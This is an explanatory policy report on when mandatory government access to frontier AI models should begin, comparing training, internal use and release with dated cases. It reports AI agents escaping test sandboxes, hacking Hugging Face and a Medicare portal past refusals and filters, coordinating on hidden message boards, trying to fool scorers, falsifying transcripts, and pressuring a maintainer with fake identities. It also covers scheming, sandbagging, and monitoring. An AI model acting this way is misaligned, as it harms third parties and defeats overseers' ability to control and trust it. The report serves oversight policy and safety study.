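# When Mandatory Government Access to an AI Model Should Begin: Training, Internal Use or Release

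## What is government access to an AI model, and when could it begin?

Government access to an AI model means that a state body can examine the model itself by questioning it, testing a version without its safeguards, or inspecting the files and records behind it. If a state requires companies to give this access, the duty can begin while a company is still training the model, when the company's own staff or AI systems start using it for real work, or when the company releases it to outsiders. Under most agreements and bills so far, it begins at release. The companies concerned are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train models at or near the highest level of capability. They work with their strongest models for weeks or months before release and never release some of them, so a government that waits for release gets access to most models late and to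 a few not at all.

### The life of a model

A model of this kind consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training. Before training, the developer chooses a design, collects data and reserves chips. From those choices it can estimate the run's training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Lawmakers often use training compute to decide which models a rule covers, because a company can count it. At this stage there is no trained model to query, but an official could read the plan and the chip reservations and talk to the people in charge. A duty that begins here is in substance a duty to notify the state that a model is coming, without giving access to it.

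In pre-training, the model works through a vast body of text and learns to predict how it continues. The run can last for weeks or months, and the developer saves copies along the way, called checkpoints, which a tester can load and query. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes checkpoints among the things that outside testers could receive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds checkpoint histories, training records, and logs that let an auditor compare the computing power a company declared with the power it used. A pre-training checkpoint is hard to test because it continues text and does not reliably follow instructions, so a poor result may mean only that the model has not yet been trained to do so. Drawing out what a model can do is called elicitation, and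 testers would have to do most of it themselves with a raw checkpoint.

Post-training turns the raw model into a usable assistant or agent. The developer shows it examples of good answers and applies reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when it succeeds at tasks. The model also learns to refuse harmful requests. By this stage several versions exist, including a "helpful-only" one that complies with any request and that companies keep for research. Brundage and colleagues note that reinforcement learning and the computing power a model uses while it answers have both grown in importance relative to pre-training. An assessment of a checkpoint from the end of pre-training can therefore go out of date before the product exists.

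The developer's own tests overlap with government testing. Its staff check whether the model can help with cyberattacks or weapons, try to break the safeguards, and write up what they find. A government tester could ask for the results, the methods and scoring rules behind them, and the logs of what the model wrote.

Internal use is nominally the next stage. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define it as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, and they separate it from development, in which the tool is not yet operational. A tester at this stage could examine the model in use, including which code and data it can reach, which other AI systems it can call on, and what its logs contain. The version used inside the company may differ a good deal from the one customers later get. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI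 Behind Closed Doors*, expect internal systems to have weaker safeguards and wider permissions, possibly including the right to change the company's code, though they concede that much of this is speculation because outsiders have so little evidence. They also point out that a company can put a system to work at any stage of its safety development, even before the safeguards exist. Internal use may therefore overlap with development, beginning with a checkpoint halfway through post-training, before anyone has finished testing it.

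Release has two steps, a limited release to chosen partners and a public release to everyone. At this stage a tester can examine the product customers use, including its filters, standing instructions and tools, and can also draw on users' complaints and incident reports. Developers keep changing the weights and the software around them after release, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Kwon and Casper think the problem is worse for systems used inside the company, where no customers depend on a stable version and staff can keep changing a system with no release date to mark the change.

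### Kinds of access, from documents to presence on site

Charnock and colleagues and Brundage and colleagues wrote mainly about independent testers, but their lists serve for a government as well.

The lightest form of access is to documents. A company may only confirm something, as when OpenAI once attested to METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Or it may share full internal reports and transcripts of attempts to make the model misbehave. Documents help even a tester who can query the model, since they can show whether it failed a dangerous task because it lacked the ability or because it had standing instructions not to answer.

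A tester with query access to the finished model sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Charnock and colleagues class this as black-box access. It reveals few company secrets, but no tester can try every possible input, and the results depend heavily on the tester's skill at prompting. Safeguards can also hide what a model is capable of, since a model that refuses to explain an attack may still contain the knowledge needed to carry one out.

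Testers can get a better estimate of the most a model can do by querying a version without safeguards. The company either supplies a helpful-only model or switches off the classifiers, which are separate programs that screen prompts and answers. Testers still see only the model's inputs and outputs.

Some forms of deeper access don't include the model's weights. A tester may see the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word, or train the model further on the tester's own data, which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting leaves hidden. With full, or white-box, access, the tester can trace and alter the signals inside the network, and so find behaviour that no prompt had produced. Deeper access also carries more risk. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which researchers inferred details of a model's architecture from next-word probabilities alone. A government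 can have deep access without holding a copy of the weights, because testers can work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or they can work at the developer's site.

Besides examining the model, inspectors on site can read sensitive papers in a closed room, interview staff, sit in on meetings and follow a process from beginning to end. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear power, where the US regulator keeps inspectors at the plants with live access to monitoring data. The appeal for AI is that inspectors could see who uses a model, with what permissions, and whether staff follow the company's announced rules, which they could not learn by querying the model.

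Short testing periods limit all of these. Charnock and colleagues report that the outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, including AISI, had a week or less, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. They argue that testers with three weeks or less can seldom design new tests or repair failed ones. But a longer period can also make the results less accurate, because the model may change so much in those 20 days that the testers' version no longer matches the one the company releases.

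### Coverage, trigger, depth and hold

Debates about government testing often conflate four questions. Suppose a law applies to every company that trains a model above a set amount of compute. When such a company plans a release, it must let a state body query the model without safeguards, and it may not release the model for thirty days. The compute threshold determines coverage, meaning which developers and models fall under the law. The planned release is the trigger, the event that starts the duty. Depth is the kind of access, here queries without safeguards. The thirty days are a hold, a period in which the developer may not take the next step while the state examines the model. Legislators could change any of these without changing the others. For instance, they could move the trigger to the first internal use and drop the hold.

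Real arrangements combine these powers and starting points in unexpected ways. Kwon and Casper describe a bill before the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, that would give regulators deep access by letting them request code, data and weights, but enforcement would begin only when a company releases a system externally. California's SB 53 reaches internal use early, but through quarterly summaries, which amount to notice. The Next Web stressed in May 2026 that the US government's agreements with developers let it see models before release but give it no power to delay or block it.

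Which models a law covers and when access begins constrain each other. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define the frontier by performance, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. They admit that thresholds based on compute, revenue or spending are easier to administer, and that their own definition misses a specialised model that is dangerous in one field and mediocre elsewhere. But nobody can measure a model's performance before it exists, so if the duty is to begin before or early in training, lawmakers more or less have to use compute or company size instead.

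The three candidate triggers for government access are training, internal use and release. A training trigger addresses dangers that arise before anyone uses the model, such as theft of the weights or a hazardous ability that testers could spot in a checkpoint. An internal-use trigger addresses harm that starts inside the company, where a model may run with few safeguards and wide permissions, whether or not the company releases it. A release trigger addresses harm that outsiders might cause or suffer once they can use the model.

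The word "deployment" can refer to either internal use or public release. In most of the more than 20 American and European legal texts that Stix and colleagues examined, "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release, and some definitions explicitly included internal use. American officials, however, use "pre-deployment evaluations" to mean tests before public release. A promise of pre-deployment testing therefore leaves unclear whether testers will get access before the company's own engineers start relying on the model.

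### Who does the testing today

State testing bodies exist partly because some tests require secret information. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* justified the institute partly by arguing that only governments can run national security evaluations, which require very sensitive knowledge. Brundage and colleagues would leave most of the checking to private auditors, because they can pay more and having them spreads power more widely.

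In the United States, the testing depends on voluntary agreements, which companies can leave at any time. It is run by a small centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The centre started in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under President Trump, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, provided for access to major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had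 by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that the centre received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in November 2023. AISI reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and by December 2025 it had tested more than 30 advanced models. It too depends on goodwill, because it has no legal power to make a company share a model, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out. In September 2026, AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, the latest version of Anthropic's most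 powerful cyber model. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models until American authorities judged them secure. In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quoted his caution that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

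## How long do companies use models before releasing them, and for what?

Companies announce when customers get a model but rarely publish when their own staff started using it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, gives both dates. Anthropic made an early version available inside the company on 24 February 2026 and released the model to a small group of partners on 7 April, six weeks later. The partners maintain important software infrastructure and may use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic decided against general release because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company said its own safety policy had not required that decision.

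Those six weeks overlapped with the model's development. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that staff used Mythos Preview widely in the later stages of its development. Most of the test results in the card come from the final saved version, not the one staff received in February. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, so Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour review before wide internal use, to gain some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Anthropic already treated first internal use as a point that called for a check, though its own staff did the checking.

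Neither OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) nor its *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a comparable first date for GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship, so outsiders have to estimate how long OpenAI had the model before release. OpenAI ran training experiments on Astra-class models between 20 July and 6 August, mostly to test new safety and security measures. By 7 August it had finished enough internal evaluations to say that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Selected customers got the model on 3 September, with paying ChatGPT users to follow, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI therefore had Astra for at least about four weeks before the first customers did.

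Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, guessed that staff got access in late July, which would make the gap five or six weeks. He based this on a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from about $150 in July to about $600 in late August. OpenAI has not confirmed his guess, and the company was restricting work with Astra for part of that time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows only that the company added alignment tests that Astra models had to pass before internal use, and a restricted first period before staff could use them more widely as coding agents.

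OpenAI delayed Astra's release by some weeks as a precaution after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). Holding a model back to strengthen its safeguards also lengthens the period in which only the company's staff have it. If mandatory access begins at release, the government may therefore wait longest for access to the most worrying models. The company may also be training its next model by then. OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, six days before the first customers got Astra.

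The gap between training and release was already long for GPT-4. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, 28 to 32 weeks later. By then, Microsoft had been running an early version in its Bing search engine for five weeks without identifying it as GPT-4.

### Models that may never be released

Some models do useful work inside a company for months without being released. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model built to work on its own for very long periods. In about May 2026, OpenAI announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old claim about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A limited number of staff used the model until OpenAI paused access because of unwanted behaviour that its tests had not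 caught. The company restored limited access after adding safeguards. The model was still internal when OpenAI published this account on 20 July, at least two months after the model's first public result.

OpenAI's mathematics model has a similar history. In October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts written by the model, without releasing the model itself. OpenAI did plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but The Wall Street Journal reported in September that the company had shelved the release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. A rule that starts government access at release would not have covered any of these three models by then, and it may never cover GPT-6.1 Astra.

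| Model | First internal use or end of training | Limited release | Public release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training ended August 2022; first use not disclosed | February 2023, in Bing | 14 March 2023 | 28 to 32 weeks from end of training to public release |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | None | 6 weeks to limited release |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not disclosed; internal evaluations done by 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | From September 2026, in stages | At least about 4 weeks to limited release; 5 to 6 on Willison's guess |
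| OpenAI's long-horizon model | Not disclosed; in use by about May 2026 | None by 20 July 2026 | None by 20 July 2026 | At least 2 months |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Not disclosed | None when results appeared in October 2026 | None when results appeared in October 2026 | Open |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Not disclosed | None reported | Planned for October 2026, then shelved | Open |

Six models from two companies are too few for an average, and the companies that published nothing may have shorter or longer gaps. The "not disclosed" entries have a common cause. Kwon and Casper note that a released system produces user reports, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors, while one in internal use does not. Outsiders therefore learn what the developer decides to publish. Even a conscientious risk report can go out of date quickly. Anthropic's February 2026 report covered nothing stronger than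 Claude Opus 4.6, and that same month the company's staff began using Mythos Preview, which Anthropic called significantly more capable.

### What the models do inside the company

Most of the published evidence concerns software and AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's own software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. More code does not mean proportionally more progress, because people now have to review so much of it that reviewing has become the slowest step, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* explained.

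In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leading", the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

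Anthropic made these ratings with its own models. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) reported that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI they used, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. A rater trained in the same way as the system it rates may have the same blind spots. The rise from under 1% to 26% is large enough that some of it is surely real, but outsiders can't check the exact figure.

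About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. An automatic monitor screened more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. About 50 cases a week went to a human reviewer.

OpenAI similarly claims to have built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in its research organisation. Before June, the total for agents had been lower than the total for humans. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more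 than $7,000.

OpenAI's own data also show that its agents still depended on people. Among tasks that an AI classifier judged successful and that would have taken a person four to eight hours, over half had needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Anthropic found a similar dependence. By August its interactive agents were working six times as many hours as the employees directing them, but agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. If the six-to-one figure includes the waiting, agents actively worked little more than one hour for each human hour.

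None of these totals separates unreleased models from released ones. Many of the 30,000 agents may run on released versions of Claude. Charnock, Moreno and their co-authors recommend that companies disclose the share of internal computing that goes to each. The totals show how much AI research now relies on AI, but only the dated cases in the table show that companies also rely on unreleased models.

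### How much faster research has become

If models inside a company speed up the building of their successors, a government that waits for release loses more than a few weeks, because the next model also arrives sooner. The size of that effect is disputed, and the highest estimates come from staff. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, before any partner had Mythos Preview, the median respondent put their output with the model at about four times the normal level. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, disputes that figure in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Its low-confidence guess is that Mythos Preview made employees about 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times in research engineering alone.

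Anthropic was sceptical too. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research. Some employees credited the model with major contributions of its own in the first weeks of internal use, but the company wrote that such claims "have not held up", as quoted in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*. Anthropic also judged that the model had not crossed the threshold in its safety policy, the point where AI compresses two years of progress into one, but it was less confident of this than for any earlier model. Part of the difficulty is that the tests have become too easy. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff for Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos Preview, because Opus 4.6 had already saturated most of the relevant tests.

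Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic called AI's speed-up of its research significant, but still did not believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. In September, Anthropic again reported no sustained doubling in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports a later estimate by METR that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw information on training and computing power and results from unreleased models, and they could interview staff. METR attributed about 80% of the improvement to the use of AI in research and found that growth in computing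 power did not explain it. If the 80% refers to the increase over the old pace, AI use alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level, which is compatible with Anthropic's denial that AI had doubled it.

METR gave several reasons to treat its estimate with caution. The estimate rests on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, which favours tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Anthropic left most of the evidence METR considered most useful out of the public report, to protect details that could help competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. Researchers also used the models mainly as assistants, and the acceleration so far depends on people directing the work, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions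 could soon matter more. The case for early access requires only that staff do faster research with models the state has not yet examined, not a self-sustaining loop in which AI builds AI without people, and the evidence for faster research is fairly good.

### What a gap of three or six months hides

The gap can be roughly sized using METR's measure of task length, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Anthropic estimated that this length doubles roughly every four months. If the doubling is steady, the length grows by a factor of 2^(*g*/4) over a gap of *g* months, which is about 1.7 for three months and 2.8 for six. If the best model available to outsiders can handle tasks that take a person eight hours, a company three months ahead would have a model that handles tasks of about 13 hours, and a company six months ahead would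 have one that handles tasks of nearly 23 hours.

The calculation assumes that the internal model is on the trend when staff start to use it and that the public model is exactly one gap behind. The result is sensitive to the doubling time. With a doubling time of seven months, the same two gaps mean that the internal model can do tasks about 1.3 and 1.8 times as long as the public model can. With a doubling time of three months, the factors are 2 and 4. A model that can do longer tasks is also not necessarily more dangerous, since it could become much better at long software tasks and no better at designing a pathogen.

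With a four-month doubling time, the six weeks before the limited release of Mythos Preview would put Anthropic's staff ahead of outsiders by a factor of only about 1.3. But models improve in steps, and a smooth curve understates the large ones. Anthropic reported that this model's gains exceeded its earlier trend. In *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, one forecaster used an index that combines many benchmarks and concluded that Anthropic had made about half a year's normal progress in two months. That is a factor of 2.8 at the same doubling time. Anthropic's staff had an early version of this model six weeks before its first outside partners did.

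## What has gone wrong before release, and would earlier access have caught it?

A company's head start over outsiders is a safety problem only if a model can do harm while it is still inside the company. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that it can. Manufacturers test cars and medical devices before sale because the main danger is to the customer, but a powerful model can also endanger people who never use it. Malicious outsiders could steal the weights, and employees could misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons. The model could also pursue goals that nobody gave it, such as by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's computers, and it could start doing so during training.

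The risk of theft lasts longest. A company can end the risk from sale or internal use by withdrawing the model or barring its staff from using it, but someone can steal the weights from the time the model exists until the company deletes them.

Government testing would help with some of these dangers more than others. It cannot prevent the theft of a model's weights, but it can help officials judge how well the company should guard them. Access limits and logs do more than testing to stop a dishonest employee. But testers can look directly for a model's tendency to act against instructions, so the strongest argument for early access is the danger of models acting on their own. METR, addressing developers rather than governments, asked them to forecast capabilities before training and to test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use at the latest. It still considered testing before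 release necessary, though insufficient.

In April 2025 Stix and colleagues, of Apollo Research, described two scenarios in more detail. In one, a company hands its AI research to a system without knowing that the system is scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). The system gathers computing power or sabotages the safety research that would have produced better-behaved successors. As it takes over more of the work, the staff understand less of what it builds. In the other scenario, which does not require the AI to misbehave, a company's internal research speeds up so much that a few people gain enough power to disrupt democratic institutions before outsiders notice.

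To guard against a secret build-up of power, a government mainly needs to know how capable the internal models are and who uses them, so notice and regular reports might be enough. Catching a scheming system requires tests, but the system could deliberately do badly on them to avoid tighter safeguards. In 2025 the evidence for scheming came from controlled experiments, and Stix and colleagues called some of the behaviour observed in them incompetent. In all of the best-documented incidents of 2026, models overstepped their limits while trying to complete tasks the company had set. None involved stolen weights or a dishonest employee.

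### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well two models could turn a security flaw into a working attack, with some of their safeguards off. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few staff used the research model, and OpenAI did not intend to release it, but OpenAI had called it a "pre-release" model in its first public statement. If government access begins at release, whether a model is covered can depend on how the company describes its plans.

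Agents running on the two models got out of their sealed test environment and reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems, ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

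Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions from Hugging Face, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

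The trouble had begun two months earlier, during training. On 8 May an agent that could not access files it needed tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal store of software packages. By 26 May other agents had got through that way, and an internal team had noticed. On the same day, agents in an unrelated training or test workload used other people's exposed passwords to create a repository on Hugging Face. On 27 June a security alert led responders to agents using the package store as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the store. OpenAI closed the holes it knew of and resumed cyber testing on 7 July, and a new message board appeared the next day.

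OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that its incident managers did not understand what the message board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and had reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data were affected. By then, agents were also attacking OpenAI's research systems. Some of these agents ran on another unreleased model from the same family as GPT-6 Astra. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to connect its models to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, and it went public the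 next day.

### Anthropic's test runs, the Medicare portal and a training run in September

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations across six of them. The earliest incidents date from April. In each of the six runs, the model had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional network and was told that it had no internet access. However, the test environment, supplied by a contractor called Irregular, was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

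Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model recognised at some point in its written reasoning that the company was real, but this did not lead it to stop. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

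Anthropic does not plan a general release of the research model. It does not say whether customers already had Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5 when the runs took place. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false information about where they were. That explanation fits Opus 4.7 worst, since it carried on after the evidence had changed. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing.

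On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, refused its request for data. The agent got around the refusal and opened non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

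Press accounts disagree about the stage the model had reached. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* describes an internal capability evaluation, while BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* describes a training exercise. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) calls the system a research model. None suggests that customers had access to it.

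According to TechRadar, OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, 54 days after it happened. The company told the Australian government 30 days after that, in an email to a public inbox. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a small site's summary of the published accounts, adds that officials read the email a day later but did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. The government had not detected the access on its own.

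Less is public about the most recent case. The Press Trust of India reported in September, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run had got past a filter on internet addresses and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other work in which its most capable models use tools. It had already spent two months tightening its controls. After the July break-in, it had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and restricted work that could reach the internet, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

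### Which trigger would have fired in time?

The four cases compare as follows, with access assumed to begin at the first release, the first internal use or the start of training.

| Case and model | Release trigger | Internal-use trigger | Training trigger | Would a government tester have seen the problem? | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July: unreleased research model and the commercial GPT-5.6 Sol, both under test | No for the research model | Only if use by a few researchers counts | Yes, about two months before | Probably the tendency to break out; the holes in the test environment only by inspecting it | Containment, and acting on alerts |
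| Anthropic's three organisations, from April: Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model, all under test | Unclear for two models; no for the research model | Unclear | Yes | Perhaps the readiness to carry on; probably not the open connection | Containment and live monitoring, including at contractors |
| Medicare portal, June: research model in training or under test | Probably not | Unclear | Yes, if the law covers the model | Perhaps the tendency; the access itself only in the logs | Incident reporting and limits on internet access |
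| OpenAI, 20 September: model in training | No | Not unless staff already used an earlier version | Yes | Only with access to training logs | Containment |

A training trigger would have applied in all four cases, but only because it is the earliest of the three. An internal-use trigger does worse than METR's and Apollo's arguments might suggest, because these incidents happened in training and in tests, before or apart from staff's daily work. METR's minimum, testing before widespread internal use, would not clearly have covered the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because only a few people used it. The case that best fits an internal-use trigger is OpenAI's long-horizon model, whose unwanted behaviour was discovered while staff were using it. Legislators could close much of the gap by counting a test as internal use whenever the model can run code and might reach a network.

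Early access is useful only if the testers then find the problem. AISI's work suggests that good testers would have found the tendency to break rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which AISI published in July 2026, reports that every model the institute had checked for cheating, including GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted it at least some of the time. One test had no solution because AISI had set it up wrongly. A model responded by running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test systems, which set off a security alert. OpenAI's agents had behaved much the same way in May, when their tasks were blocked.

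AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks that the details of training matter a great deal. If so, testers can't infer how an unreleased research model will behave from a related commercial model. OpenAI's later review of its records also suggests that training matters. Cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more frequent during the training runs that produced the research model, and training sometimes rewarded them. Officials with access to those records could in principle have seen the trend, but OpenAI itself recognised it only in hindsight and improved its search methods only after the break-in.

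Testers would also need the right version of the model. When OpenAI reran the test with the standing instructions and software that customers get in ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some comparisons. So a government tester who queried only the customer version at release would probably have seen very little of this behavior, even if the research model had been headed for market.

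Even when evaluators test the right version of a model, the evidence can mislead them. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found small passages that agents had falsified to disguise which commands they ran. OpenAI maintains that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. AISI combines an automatic monitor with manual review and treats the resulting figures as a lower bound.

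The more serious doubt is whether finding the problem would have changed anything. OpenAI staff had seen agents on the message board in May and again in June, and testing continued. A government tester without the power to halt testing could have told the company little that some of its staff did not already know. An outsider might still have made a difference, having no test schedule to protect, by taking the June alert to senior managers. But the Hugging Face case supports early access mainly where it comes with a power to halt testing or a duty on the company to respond.

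For two of the four cases, prompt incident reporting might have achieved more than earlier government access. If OpenAI had been obliged to report unauthorised internet use within days, officials could have heard about the events of 26 May more than six weeks before the July attack. Australia might have learned of the Medicare access in mid-August instead of September. But a company can't report what it has not noticed, and OpenAI took 54 days to notice the Medicare access, so a reporting duty would have to come with a duty to keep and review logs.

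METR has proposed independent investigations after serious incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the company's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The inquiry at OpenAI was much narrower. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site, OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published, and the earlier training incidents were outside their remit. But they had more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and they say that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI took out nothing important to their conclusions. The findings of such an investigation could protect people from later incidents, though they would come too late for the first victim.

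### When the testers cause the incident

More testing also gives capable models with their safeguards off more chances to attack something. AISI encountered this danger itself within days of publishing its findings on cheating. Its *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two simulated networks in which it ran seven models a total of 122 times. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

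In the worst incident, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Agents also left messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts left for them. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

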